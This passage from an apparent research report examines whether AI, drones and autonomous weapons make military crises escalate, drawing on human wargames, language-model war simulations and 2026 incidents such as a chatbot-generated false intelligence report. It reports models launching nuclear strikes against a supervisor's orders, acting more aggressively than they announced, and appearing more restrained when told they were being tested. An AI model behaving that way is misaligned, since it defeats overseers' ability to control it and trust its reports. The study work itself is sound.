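Whether the aircraft had a crew also affected where teams would send American forces. Two of the teams that lost a crew planned to send troops into Katunia to recover the bodies and destroy sensitive wreckage. Only one drone team considered a similar operation, and only if it was easy. The drone teams preferred diplomatic protests, threats of sanctions, a higher state of alert or a show of force near the border, on the ally's side. One moved later reconnaissance flights further from the border.

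According to Lin-Greenberg, players on six of the seven teams worried that retaliation could cause unwanted escalation, so the teams that chose strikes mostly knew the danger. They tried to limit it, for example by hitting a single missile site from friendly airspace or by bombing hangars where few people would die. But they thought the deaths required a forceful reply. The drone teams joked about the loss, and one team agreed, "We are not going to war over a Predator."

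The drone teams still worried about looking weak, more than Lin-Greenberg had expected, because Katunia might attack a crewed aircraft next. One team planned to protect future drones with fighter escorts and threatened force if Katunia attacked again. The escorts would have put pilots within range of the same missiles, so a second incident could have been much more serious.

To check the result with a larger sample, Lin-Greenberg gave a similar scenario to 158 US military officers in a survey experiment. They chose from five responses: doing nothing, a diplomatic protest, economic sanctions, a show of force, or a limited airstrike on the missile site. On average, officers chose a milder response to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft. The difference held even when the pilot had been rescued, so deaths alone do not explain it. Because the strongest option was one limited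 airstrike, the survey could not measure whether officers wanted to go further.

Both experiments relied on people with military experience, while elected leaders might care more about public anger or the cost of a war. Katunia's moves were scripted, so no team faced a live opponent. The Predator was remotely piloted, unarmed and in an ally's airspace. Officers might have much less sympathy for one of their own side's autonomous boats if it had just fired on someone, and the opponent would be responding to an attack rather than to the loss of a machine.

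Lin-Greenberg expects states to show less restraint if their losses mount, especially if they have few drones. In another of Lin-Greenberg's wargames, players were more willing to shoot down a rival's drones if they thought retaliation was unlikely. Responding calmly to each loss can therefore invite more attacks, so there may be more clashes even if each one is less dangerous.

### Autonomy settings and machine speed

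RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) describes a wargame in which players commanded forces with AI and autonomous systems in a conventional conflict. The speed of the autonomous systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. Players also changed how much autonomy their systems had in order to show resolve and commitment.

These two findings suggest a problem with using autonomy to signal resolve. Suppose a coastal state wants to show that it will defend a strait, so it sets its boats to fire automatically instead of asking permission. This also removes its chance to reconsider. If an enemy drone then fires a warning shot, the boats may sink it, and the enemy's automatic systems may fire at the boats. The two sides would then be in a battle before either government had decided whether the warning shot justified one. The state could also show resolve by moving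 a crewed warship closer, and the captain could still choose not to fire.

RAND concluded that crewed systems may deter better than uncrewed ones, but also that replacing crewed systems with uncrewed ones may not look like a weaker security commitment. Both can be true if an ally cares mostly about whether the United States keeps enough military power nearby, while an opponent cares more about whether Washington would have to respond to an attack. In that case, a navy that replaced a frigate with uncrewed boats could make an attack more tempting without alarming its ally.

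RAND also warned that machines are likely to be worse than people at understanding signals, particularly signals of de-escalation. A captain may turn a ship away to end a confrontation or to reach a better firing position, and software that tracks threats may treat both manoeuvres alike. An article from the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, which discusses the game, argues that planners must now consider people deterring machines, machines deterring people and machines deterring each other. An opponent may not know which signals a machine would interpret as reassuring.

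The game was exploratory and had no comparison version in which people made every decision. It shows that players with fast autonomous forces can escalate, but not how often they would, or whether the same players would have escalated with crewed ships.

### Knowing what the rival's AI can do

*Algorithmic Stability*, a study by the Washington research centre CSIS, examined how uncertainty about a rival's AI affects a crisis. In early 2023, CSIS had 29 players with at least ten years of national security experience play Green State. Green's ally, Orange State, had a maritime dispute with Purple State, and Green and Purple both had nuclear weapons. CSIS randomly divided the players into two groups. One received an intelligence estimate of how widely Purple used AI, while the other knew that Purple had AI but not how much it had or how it used it.

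Each player began by choosing three of 24 diplomatic, informational, military and economic responses. CSIS rated the responses from 1 to 6 by how much pressure they would put on Purple. The group that knew about Purple's AI chose ten responses at the lowest level, compared with four in the other group, because they expected Purple's systems to detect even weak signals. The group that didn't know used more medium-strength responses to test Purple, with 60 per cent of its choices at level 3, compared with 36 per cent in the informed group. But the average pressure did not differ significantly between the groups.

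Purple then struck an airfield and a naval base in Orange State, killing four of Green's military advisers. In the last round it attacked Green's satellites, early-warning radars, home airfields and ports. Players who knew about Purple's AI replied with limited strikes and tried to leave Purple a way out. Those who did not know chose a stronger conventional response, partly to make up for their lack of information. This was the only statistically significant difference between the groups. Neither group's response crossed the nuclear threshold, and their estimates of the nuclear risk did not differ significantly.

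CSIS concluded that the balance of AI capabilities did not change players' general strategy. The experiment supports a narrower conclusion, because both groups faced a rival with AI and differed only in what they knew about it. CSIS recommends a future version in which the rival has no AI. The small sample is another problem. If 30 per cent of all informed officials and 60 per cent of uninformed ones would choose a strong response, an experiment with 15 people in each group would detect this difference less than half the time.

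The significant result also needs to be replicated. CSIS reports at least six comparisons between the groups. If there were no real differences and the tests were independent, the chance that at least one would be significant at the usual 5 per cent level would be about 26 per cent. The result is more believable because the players explained why uncertainty led them to respond more strongly. If it holds, a government that confines its AI systems to a region could further reduce the danger by telling its rival what they do, although that might reveal their weaknesses.

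Players also had to choose which part of Purple's military network to attack. Those who did not know about Purple's AI preferred to attack its weapons. Those who did know wanted to disrupt the software that advised its leaders, which they hoped would slow the crisis down. But they were wary of striking large data centres, because these are often close to civilian energy and telecommunications facilities, and they feared that civilian deaths would draw Purple deeper into the war. A data centre outside the theatre may therefore have some protection even if it helps to choose targets inside it.

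### The Stanford games and other recent games

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) describes Stanford wargames in which 214 experts, in 48 teams, responded to a fictional crisis near the Taiwan Strait in 2026. The games began with an AI weapon that could kill people by mistake. An American aircraft carrier and its escorts faced many small vessels of China's maritime militia. The players advised the US president, whose priorities were, in order, to protect American lives, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalation.

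Each team first recommended rules for using a new AI weapon. The researchers randomly varied whether teams were told that its accuracy was high or low, and that its crew was well or poorly trained. In the next move, the president used the weapon regardless of the team's advice, and a misfire caused casualties among the Chinese militia. The teams then had to respond to a China that wanted either to escalate or to preserve the status quo.

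Neither accuracy nor training had a significant effect on what the teams recommended, but China's behaviour did. Players were not noticeably more willing to use a more accurate weapon, which is some evidence against the worry that better machines encourage recklessness. But players may also have paid little attention to a label such as "high accuracy", and a sample of 48 teams could be too small to detect a moderate effect. The effect of China's behaviour suggests that after a machine's error, the other government's next step matters more than the machine's specifications.

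The game did not test whether the players could have prevented the accident, because their earlier advice could not change the second move. A Hoover Institution briefing (2023) told them to respect this and the other rules even if parts of the game seemed unrealistic. The series ran from August 2023 to November 2024 and included people from government, the armed forces, industry and universities (Schneider, Lamparth and Trinkunas, archive entry for *AI GONE AWRY Game, 2023-2024*). Most of the views in the sample were American, so the results are weaker evidence of how officials in Beijing would respond.

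A later version put Americans in the role of Chinese leaders. *How AI could make wars go nuclear*, a journalist's account of a game in autumn 2025, describes a bipartisan group of staffers and China policy specialists who played the vice-chairs of China's Central Military Commission and advised the Chinese president. A naval commander asked them for permission to turn on an AI system that could coordinate the defences of every Chinese ship in the region. The system had never been used in combat and had reached 95 per cent accuracy in tests. At that rate, a system classifying 200 vessels in a crowded strait would misclassify about ten.

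The journalist's group turned the system on but required a person to give the final order to fire. The system later malfunctioned and fired on an American vessel anyway, killing US personnel. American ships then began joint patrols with Taiwan's navy, and Washington came close to a formal alliance with Taiwan. Every group in the game kept a person in the loop, however dangerous the crisis became, whereas players in RAND's game raised or lowered autonomy to send messages. The Stanford players may have been more cautious because they were advising a head of state about an untested system, while RAND's players were managing forces during a conflict.

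*Experts warn of AI warfare risk* (Ruberry, September 2026) cited recent Stanford wargames in connection with the danger of military miscalculation caused by AI. These were probably from the same series. The games show that experts can be reluctant to delegate the decision to fire, but the accident was scripted, so they provide no estimate of how often such a system would fail.

Between June 2025 and April 2026, RAND ran seven two-hour games in which China used influence campaigns to exploit American anger about AI and then escalated to physical attacks on AI infrastructure far from any battlefield. RAND's *Infinite Potential* reports that the players, who acted as US policymakers, struggled to work out who was responsible in time to respond. The scenario was about domestic unrest, not a regional war, but similar attacks could hit computers that a regional force relies on. A geographic limit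 would then be hard to enforce because the victim might not know who had broken it.

### Safety rules for uncrewed craft

CNAS and the Hoover Institution used a tabletop game to examine whether safety rules could prevent incidents between uncrewed forces. Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon* describes the scenario, a confrontation in the South China Sea in about 2030. The United States sends a carrier group to support the Philippines against Chinese incursions, and both countries deploy many uncrewed submarines, surface vessels and aircraft. Tom Shugart, a retired US submarine commander at CNAS, prepared several options for the rules, from an American statement of norms to extensive negotiations with China.

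The players concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt the rules even if China refused to, or agreed and then broke them. Shugart said the United States would give up little, because it would probably program its craft to behave that way anyway, and that a public declaration could put pressure on Beijing and shape later talks. Shugart also said that if one side's craft behave predictably, there are fewer ways for an encounter to go wrong. Breaking Defense compares this to careful driving, which makes an accident less likely even though it can't stop a reckless driver from hitting you.

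The argument is strongest for collisions and weaker for deliberate provocation, because an opponent can exploit a craft that always gives way. CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024) also acknowledges that agreements do not constrain a government that wants to escalate, and that a violation can give the other side a reason to respond in kind. A unilateral US rule may avoid some of that trouble, since China would have no commitment to violate. But it would also give Washington less reason to expect the same restraint from China.

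CNAS recommends considering zones that exclude armed uncrewed systems. It also discusses a real case of regional limits, the agreements between China and India that restricted forces and weapons near their disputed border. These did not prevent deadly clashes from 2020 onward, but CNAS thinks they may have kept the death toll down, because soldiers fought with fists and clubs instead of firearms. Cooperation has since deteriorated, and some Indians regard the agreements as nearly meaningless. A regional weapons limit can apparently make a clash less violent without preventing it, at least while both sides respect the limit.

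The game mainly produced expert judgements about which rules would help. These are useful for finding practical problems, such as existing safety rules that require a lookout on board. But they are weaker evidence than a comparison of how randomly assigned teams acted with and without the rules, and the players may lose confidence in a rule once a real attack happens.

### Why drones can calm a crisis and fast fire can worsen it

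Lin-Greenberg's games and RAND's game mostly concern different stages of a crisis, which helps explain why Lin-Greenberg's seem to show that uncrewed systems make crises safer and RAND's seems to show the opposite. Lin-Greenberg's players had already lost a drone and had half an hour to decide how to respond. In RAND's game, machines could act before people had considered whether a loss justified a reply. People may care little about losing a drone, but that makes escalation less likely only if someone has time to decide not to retaliate.

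A simple model shows how much the pause could matter. Suppose each shot between two uncrewed forces provokes another shot with probability *r*. The average number of shots in an incident, including the first, is then 1/(1 − *r*). If officers approve a reply 30 per cent of the time, the average is about 1.4 shots. If machines reply 90 per cent of the time, it is ten. If each shot also has a 2 per cent chance of hitting a crewed vessel by mistake, the chance of at least one such hit per incident rises from about 3 per cent with officers to 17 per cent with machines.

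These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how machines could turn a harmless loss into one that people feel they must avenge. Once an automated exchange has killed a crew, the crisis more closely resembles the one that led all three of Lin-Greenberg's other teams to recommend strikes. The low value of each drone then does little to prevent escalation, because the officers are responding to the crew's deaths.

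Requiring human approval would restore the pause if people had enough time to use it. Lin-Greenberg's teams had 30 minutes, while the fast AI-assisted staff in the earlier illustration had four minutes for approval. No one knows whether the drone teams would have been as restrained with four minutes and a recommendation to fire already on the screen. The CSIS results are also worrying, because players who did not understand a rival's AI responded more forcefully when the fighting became serious.

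The games suggest that losing a remotely piloted aircraft overseen by a patient staff carries less risk of escalation than losing a crewed one, but that much of this advantage could disappear if the aircraft returns fire by itself. They therefore do not support a general rule that uncrewed systems are safer or more dangerous than crewed ones.

### An experiment on the boundary itself

None of these studies isolated the effect of a geographic limit. Lin-Greenberg's wargame used the same border for every team, and every team in Stanford's 2023–2024 series faced a crisis in the same waters. In the CSIS game, the war widened for both groups as part of the script. The CNAS–Hoover game dealt with sets of rules, so its conclusion cannot show what an exclusion zone alone would do.

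A suitable experiment could use two fictional states that dispute a strait. Researchers would tell half the teams that both governments had publicly agreed to keep armed patrol craft inside a marked area, and that radar on each shore would reveal a breach. The other half would receive the same briefing without the agreement. Within each half, some teams and their opponents would have autonomous boats, and the rest would have crewed ones. This would show whether an agreed boundary affects the use of autonomous boats differently from the use of crewed ones.

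The teams would first decide how many patrols to send, how close they should go to the other side's vessels and when they could fire. These choices would show whether a trusted boundary encourages governments to take more risks. Every team would then face the same incident, in which an enemy patrol boat sinks one of the team's coastguard cutters inside the marked area and the cause is unclear. Researchers would record how violent each team's response was separately from where it took place, because a limit might keep retaliation inside the strait but make it bloodier.

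The experiment would have to be large. Suppose the limit cuts the share of teams that retaliate outside the strait from 40 per cent to 20 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 per cent level, researchers would need just over 80 teams with the limit and as many without it. With four players on each team, this comes to about 650 people, three times as many as Lamparth and colleagues recruited. Testing whether the limit works equally well for crewed and autonomous boats would take even more people.

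A scripted opponent would make it practical to run so many games, but *Wargames as Data* (2023) warns that one-sided play weakens or removes the consequences of players' decisions. Researchers could therefore run a smaller set of games with two live teams to see whether the results hold when an opponent can retaliate. They should also recruit players from outside the United States and vary the time teams have to respond.

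The limit could make each incident less likely to spread but still not reduce the overall risk of escalation, because there might be more incidents. The players' patrol decisions would give some indication of whether incidents would become more frequent, although a real government could learn over several years how much it can get away with. A later version could keep the boats in the strait but move the computers that control them to the capital, to test whether players would treat those computers as part of the regional fight.

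## Simulations with language models

An experiment on regional limits with human players would need hundreds of people, but a language model can play the same crisis hundreds of times in a day. Researchers prompt the model to act as a government's leader or adviser, describe a crisis and list the actions it may take. The model chooses from the list and usually explains its choice. Researchers score each action for severity, so they can average the scores or count how often a model crosses a threshold, such as the first nuclear strike.

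Much of this work builds on wargames that Rivera and colleagues published in 2024. In each game, according to *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025), one model played all eight countries over 14 simulated days and chose from 27 actions. Actions scored from −2, for steps such as starting peace talks, to 60, for nuclear escalation, so it would take 30 offers of talks to cancel out one nuclear attack. All five models tested escalated early, and none de-escalated over the course of a game. Those models have long been superseded, but *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that Xu and colleagues found similar behaviour in 12 newer models in 2025, including nuclear strikes launched against a supervisor's orders.

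### Nuclear crisis games

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) used GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash in games where two models led nuclear-armed states that loosely resembled the Cold War superpowers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action, without seeing what the other had chosen. The 30 actions ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. The models saw descriptions of the actions but not their scores.

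Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 95 per cent of the games. Claude crossed that threshold in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. These figures count every choice from the first tactical strike upwards. Two of the higher steps are only threats against cities, so the figures may slightly overstate actual use.

All-out nuclear war happened only three times. Gemini chose it once, on the fourth turn of a scenario with intelligence of an imminent enemy first strike. GPT-5.2 reached it twice by accident. Under the rules, any nuclear-level action had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of going one to three steps further than the model had chosen, and only the side that suffered the accident knew about it. Claude threatened the enemy's cities in 64 per cent of its games but never attacked them.

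No model ever made a concession, even when it was losing. Eight of the 30 actions involved a withdrawal or gesture of restraint, and no model used any of them. The mildest action they took was to return all forces to their pre-crisis positions, which made up about 7 per cent of choices.

The models did not reliably do what they announced. GPT-5.2 did roughly what it had announced 75 per cent of the time, Claude 72 per cent and Gemini 50 per cent. Claude was reliable at low levels of force, but 70 per cent of its actions in the middle of the scale, where nuclear use begins, went further than it had announced. Some of that difference would appear even if its errors were random, because more of the possible announcements are milder than a severe action. Still, an opponent that treated Claude's announcements as limits would have been wrong most often when the stakes were high.

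Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's behaviour more than anything else did. It crossed the threshold for tactical nuclear use in 17 per cent of games without a deadline and in every game with one. It lost every game against another model when there was no deadline, but won 75 per cent of games when there was one. The games with deadlines also had different scenarios, so the deadline may not explain the whole change.

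The rules of the game probably explain much of the escalation. On each turn, the side that chose the more severe action gained territory in proportion to the difference in severity, and enough territory won the game. Nuclear strikes wore down both sides' forces, but civilian deaths did not affect the result. In one scenario, the models read that whoever struck first would probably survive. In another, they read that, with their regime at stake, "all options must be considered". The 95 per cent figure therefore describes how models play a game that rewards escalation, and is weak evidence of how often they would recommend a nuclear strike elsewhere. The differences between models are somewhat better evidence, because all three played under the same rules. But each played only 14 games, and Gemini played ten of its games with a deadline while Claude played six.

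### Experts and simulated players

Lamparth and colleagues gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o the same Taiwan Strait crisis that their 214 experts had played. Each model simulated whole teams of players, with 80 games for each set-up. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. A match means that the researchers found no significant difference, which is more likely with a small sample. But the most capable of the three models matched people least, so there is no reason to assume that better models will imitate officials more closely.

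On the first move, all three models were more likely than the experts to recommend holding fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to let the AI weapon select targets automatically. After a first move that calmed the crisis, 65 per cent of the expert teams took aggressive action on the second move, compared with 73 per cent for GPT-4, 85 per cent for GPT-3.5 and 86 per cent for GPT-4o. The human figure is uncertain by about 15 percentage points, so only the larger gaps are meaningful.

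The simulated teams were also poor substitutes for people. Lamparth and colleagues described all the players on some teams as strict pacifists and all those on others as aggressive sociopaths, but the teams' choices did not differ significantly. The simulated players also rarely disagreed, even when the prompt told them to debate. A military staff could not have used such a model to learn how a cautious enemy commander would act differently from a reckless one.

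Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, compared six newer models with students who had played the same exercises, including crises over Taiwan, the Arctic and the Middle East. In the first round, the models picked the same action as the students between 25 and 54 per cent of the time. In the second, agreement fell to between 16 and 33 per cent. The students had discussed the first-round results before choosing again, whereas the models, according to the published prompt, had to give their choices for both rounds in one answer. This difference could explain some of the drop.

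Both the models and the students chose more severe actions in the second round. Yet the models mainly cited stability and de-escalation in about a third of their explanations, and they seldom cited rivalry or power. An officer who judged a recommendation by its explanation could easily think the recommended action was milder than it was.

### Results that point the other way

Elbaum and Panter reran a version of Rivera and colleagues' game with a small model, Mistral-7B, to see whether a user without technical training could reduce escalation. They added fewer than 50 words to a prompt of about 1,800, asking the model to write down ways to de-escalate before it acted. The average escalation score fell by 57 per cent, and the model stopped taking nuclear actions. Asking it to balance its aims against the risk of unwanted reactions cut the score by 28 per cent. Adding a short summary of research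 on escalation instead of an instruction cut it by only 8 per cent.

Elbaum and Panter also lowered the model's "temperature", a setting that controls how random its answers are. Reducing it from 1 to nearly 0 cut the score by 48 per cent. They conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature.

These results are good evidence that users can reduce escalation, but they come from one model, ten games per change and a scenario that began without an attack. The game also didn't measure whether the countries achieved their aims, so the more cautious model may have given up things a government would want to keep. Users can presumably also make a model more aggressive, since a single sentence can make it more cautious.

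*An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk* (Payne, 2025) found almost no extreme escalation. Five models faced a maritime crisis, a border dispute and a threat to a trade route. They could negotiate for a certain small gain, match the opponent's move for a 50 per cent chance of a gain twice as large, or escalate for a 25 per cent chance of one four times as large. All three choices had the same expected value. In 720 usable answers to the English versions, the models chose to escalate once. A French version of the border dispute produced 12 such choices in 245 answers.

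The models did take moderate risks more often when the prompt described a possible loss. In the border dispute, they matched the opponent's move 75 per cent of the time when their country stood to lose ground and 32 per cent when it stood to gain. If models absorb this tendency from human writing, their advice would become riskier when one side is losing, which is also when it is harder to keep a conflict within its region.

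Both of Payne's studies tested Claude Sonnet 4. In the first, it escalated at most once in the English scenarios. In the second, it crossed the nuclear threshold in most of its games. The second study added an opponent, many turns and a rule that gave territory to whoever escalated further.

### How much depends on the question

The largest test so far is *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), from CSIS and the company Scale AI. It posed 151 expert-written scenarios to eight models and collected about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the models could choose not to escalate, to threaten or use conventional force, or to threaten or use nuclear force. They chose a nuclear threat in 8 to 22 per cent of answers, depending on the model, and nuclear use in under 2 per cent.

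Each model answered every question five times, with the options in random order. All five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. For 24 per cent, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others, so an officer who asked the same question twice could get either recommendation.

The models' answers also varied with the country they advised. In otherwise identical situations, they chose a nuclear threat or strike in 31 per cent of answers for North Korea and 10 per cent for the United States. This difference is not necessarily a bias, since countries have different nuclear doctrines, but it means that results from one pair of countries may not apply to another theatre.

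The language a model reasons in can also change its advice. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) had nine models advise a nuclear-armed country on the last move of a game against a country that could not retaliate. In a version where the nuclear-armed country was already certain to win, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended launching in 40 per cent of the English runs and none of the Japanese ones. When the English prompt also told it to reason in English, the rate rose to 93 per cent, compared with 37 per cent when the prompt told it to reason in Japanese. Five of the other models recommended launching in nearly every condition, whatever the language.

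A model may also behave differently when told that it is being tested. *The Prompt War* (Chupilkin, 2025) found that high domestic support and good odds of victory influenced models' willingness to invade about twice as much as the costs did. *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (Chupilkin, 2026) asked 20 newer models how willing they were to start a war, on a scale from 0 to 100. The average fell from 21 to 7 when Chupilkin added one sentence telling the models that they were being tested for alignment with human values. All 20 models became less willing, and for nine of them civilian casualties replaced the odds of success as the most important factor. Telling a model that it is being tested for safety could therefore make it look more restrained than it would be in use by a staff officer.

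GPT-5.2 took part in Payne's games, the benchmark and Touchent's experiment, so its results show how much the set-up matters.

| Set-up | Nuclear use by GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|
| One multiple-choice question about a crisis | Under 2% of answers |
| Game against a nuclear power, no deadline | 17% of games |
| Game against a nuclear power, with a deadline | 100% of games |
| Last move against a country that cannot retaliate | 93–100% of answers |

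The first two results are closer than they look, because a game contains many decisions. If a model used nuclear weapons in 2 per cent of independent decisions, it would use them at least once in 28 per cent of games lasting 16 turns, the average in Payne's study. The other two results are much higher, and in both cases the model had a strong reason to win at once. In Payne's games it might lose everything at the deadline, and Touchent told it in the prompt that its leaders expected victory. GPT-5.2's rate of nuclear use therefore varies with the scenario.

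### Borders in the games

These simulations offer little evidence about wars confined to one region, because almost none of their action lists separate where a country fights from how hard it fights. Payne's 30 actions include conventional strikes deep inside enemy territory and a nuclear attack on a military base in the enemy's homeland. Both take the war to new places, but all the actions are ranked on a single scale of severity, so a model cannot widen the war without also choosing a more severe attack. None of the 30 actions brings in another country. The benchmark by Jensen and colleagues distinguishes threats from force, and conventional weapons from nuclear ones, but does not account for where force is used. In Rivera and colleagues' game, eight countries could in principle fight each other, but the score depended on the type of action, not on how many countries the war had reached.

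Late in one of Payne's games, GPT-5.2 was losing and chose several tactical nuclear strikes, which it wrote would be "strictly limited to military targets in the disputed theater". The prompt did not require this limit, so the model apparently favoured keeping even a nuclear attack inside the region. But the rules scored the strikes by severity alone, so the limit had no effect on the game. An accident in the game then turned the strikes into an attack on the enemy's capital and cities.

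That is a single explanation, and the model may have written it to make an extreme choice sound moderate. Payne found that all three models described the first use of nuclear weapons as a distinct threshold but often crossed it. Even if models also recognised a border as a threshold, they might still cross it.

Multiple-choice questions are especially unsuited to this subject. Jensen and colleagues repeated a sample of questions with "None of the above" as an extra option, and models chose it in 19 per cent of the answers about escalation. Across all subjects, models that chose it mostly combined the listed options or attached conditions to them. A regional limit, such as attacking patrol boats only inside a strait, is one such condition.

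Researchers could test whether a public agreement on a boundary affects models' choices by mentioning the agreement in half the prompts and offering several levels of force in each of three places, for example the disputed waters, the enemy's homeland and a base in a third country. They would also have to vary the wording, the countries and the language, because these strongly affect what models choose.

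A model could quickly generate enough games for such a test, but running one model 80 times is more like asking the same adviser 80 times than asking 80 different people.

### From a game to a staff's advice

Armed forces have more use for a language model that helps with planning than for one that plays a president. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (2026) describes language models that quickly draft possible courses of action, and mentions reports that such models already support real operations. Elbaum and Panter give the example of a staff officer at US European Command who enters data on Russian troop movements and asks for ways to deter an attack. The officer would receive several options, and a commander would choose among them or reject them all.

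A model's choice takes effect at once in a wargame, but in planning a model can influence a war just as much through the options it omits or the order in which it lists them. If it never suggests a response within the theatre, the commander may not consider one. If it lists a nuclear threat among the ordinary options, officers may get used to seeing such threats, which Jensen and colleagues fear could weaken the norm against them.

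Military systems also differ from the models in these studies. They may have their own instructions, classified documents and tools, and Jensen and colleagues recommend testing each system separately. Designers could include the kind of prompt that reduced escalation in Elbaum and Panter's study and specify the limits of the theatre. Touchent had to present the nuclear decision as a move in an academic game because several models refused to answer a direct question. A government that wanted answers would probably remove such refusals, and the model might then give different advice.

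Most of this research leaves out the people who receive the advice. They might correct a reckless suggestion, or accept it because they are short of time. Researchers could give two groups of planners the same regional crisis, let one group use a model's draft, and compare how often each group's final plan includes an attack outside the theatre.

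## Case reports from the wars of 2025 and 2026

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, US forces prepared to board a Chinese ship because a chatbot had misidentified its cargo. Few public cases show so clearly how commanders can act on a language model's mistake. Other incidents from the wars of 2025 and 2026 involved software that proposed targets, tracked ships and aircraft, or helped to steer drones, and in some AI played only a small part. The same questions apply to each incident: what AI did, whether the fighting crossed a geographic or other threshold, whether AI caused the crossing, and what kept the fighting from escalating further.

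### The Chinese cargo ship

CNN first reported on 18 September 2026 that an intelligence report had circulated in the US military about a Chinese ship in the Middle East that was supposedly carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme (Lillis and Cohen, 2026, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*).

According to CNN's sources, as summarized by Ynetnews, an analyst at US Special Operations Command entered information about a Chinese ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot. The information came from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii. The chatbot combined open sources with classified intercepts and wrongly concluded that the cargo was nuclear-related. The analyst then used AI again to format the finding as a standard intelligence report, and sent it out. Commanders started to prepare an interception. Aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were getting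 ready to board when officials examined the report more closely, learned that AI had helped to produce it and found the mistake. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* reports that officials halted the operation before anything happened at sea, and the ship continued its voyage.

The account rests entirely on sources CNN did not name. Four of them described the move to intercept the ship, but Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* attributes the detail of an armed boarding party to only two. The Pentagon and the Hawaii command did not answer CNN's questions. US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, did not immediately comment, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). CNN could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial or a government product, or what the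 ship was carrying. One source called the intelligence report "entirely false", but outsiders cannot tell whether the cargo was harmless or had some other military use.

Later references to the incident add little confirmation because they rely on public reports. Senators Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons cited such reports in a letter asking for an investigation, quoted in Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures*. They wrote that the Hawaii command had distributed the false intelligence, whereas CNN reported that the analyst at Special Operations Command sent it out. FedScoop's *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo* describes a letter to President Trump in which two members of the House of Representatives, also relying on public reports, wrote that the incident could easily have led to a war with China.

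If CNN's sources are right, AI started the chain of events, although a human analyst could also have misread the manifest. The second use of AI may have mattered almost as much as the first. A report in the usual format looks like the work of a trained analyst, so its readers had no obvious reason to doubt it, as most people would know to doubt a chatbot's answer. The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* reports that US military and intelligence bodies use different AI systems under different rules, with no common guidelines.

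People stopped the operation, and they had time because a boarding takes a while to prepare. Why they looked again is not publicly known. A routine check before every boarding should catch most mistakes of this kind, but if they looked again only because one officer happened to have doubts, the next mistake might get through.

One source told CNN that the intelligence report "almost started a war", but an earlier case suggests that a boarding might have led only to a diplomatic quarrel. In 1993 American officials were convinced that a Chinese container ship, the *Yinhe*, was taking chemical weapons ingredients to Iran. The US Navy shadowed it for weeks until China agreed to an inspection in a Saudi port. The inspectors found none of the ingredients, and Beijing was furious, but nobody fired a shot. An armed boarding during a war, without China's consent, would have been more dangerous. The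 crew might have resisted, or called for help from the warships that China has kept in the Gulf of Aden since 2008.

A geographic limit on American forces would not have prevented any of this, because the aircraft, the boarding party and the ship were all in a region where the United States was already fighting. But the information came from a command responsible for a different theatre, and the ship belonged to a nuclear power that was not in the war. The United States and China did not yet have a channel for AI incidents, and even if they had, Washington could have used it to explain the mistake only after discovering it.

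Chinese state media reacted calmly in at least one prominent article. *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026) quoted Chinese analysts who saw the incident as a reason for the two countries to work together on AI safety. The reaction might have been different if American troops had boarded the ship.

### AI targeting in the Iran war and the school in Minab

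US forces struck over 1,000 targets within a day of starting the war, according to Military Times, or about one every 86 seconds. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Claude, a language model made by the US company Anthropic, suggested roughly 1,000 targets that day as part of the Maven system. *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran*, by Barnes, Schmitt and colleagues, describes a smaller role, in which Claude helps identify points of interest for intelligence officers but does not directly create targets.

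On that first day, 28 February 2026, an American Tomahawk missile hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The school stood beside a Revolutionary Guard naval base that US forces were attacking. Bloomberg reported that 123 children died, while Iranian state media put the toll at 168 children and 14 adults.

The school building had once been part of the base. Barnes and colleagues found that a fence had separated it from the base by 2016, and that satellite images showed public entrances and a sports field. An American analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 but recorded them in a tool not linked to the official target database. The database therefore still listed the building as military when the Defense Intelligence Agency supplied the data to Central Command.

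Accounts of AI's role have changed as more officials have talked. In March, officials told Barnes and colleagues that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reported that the base would have been on a list people had compiled over decades, whereas AI mostly helps find unknown or moving targets. Albergotti argued that AI would probably not have made this mistake, because even an internet search could have revealed the school.

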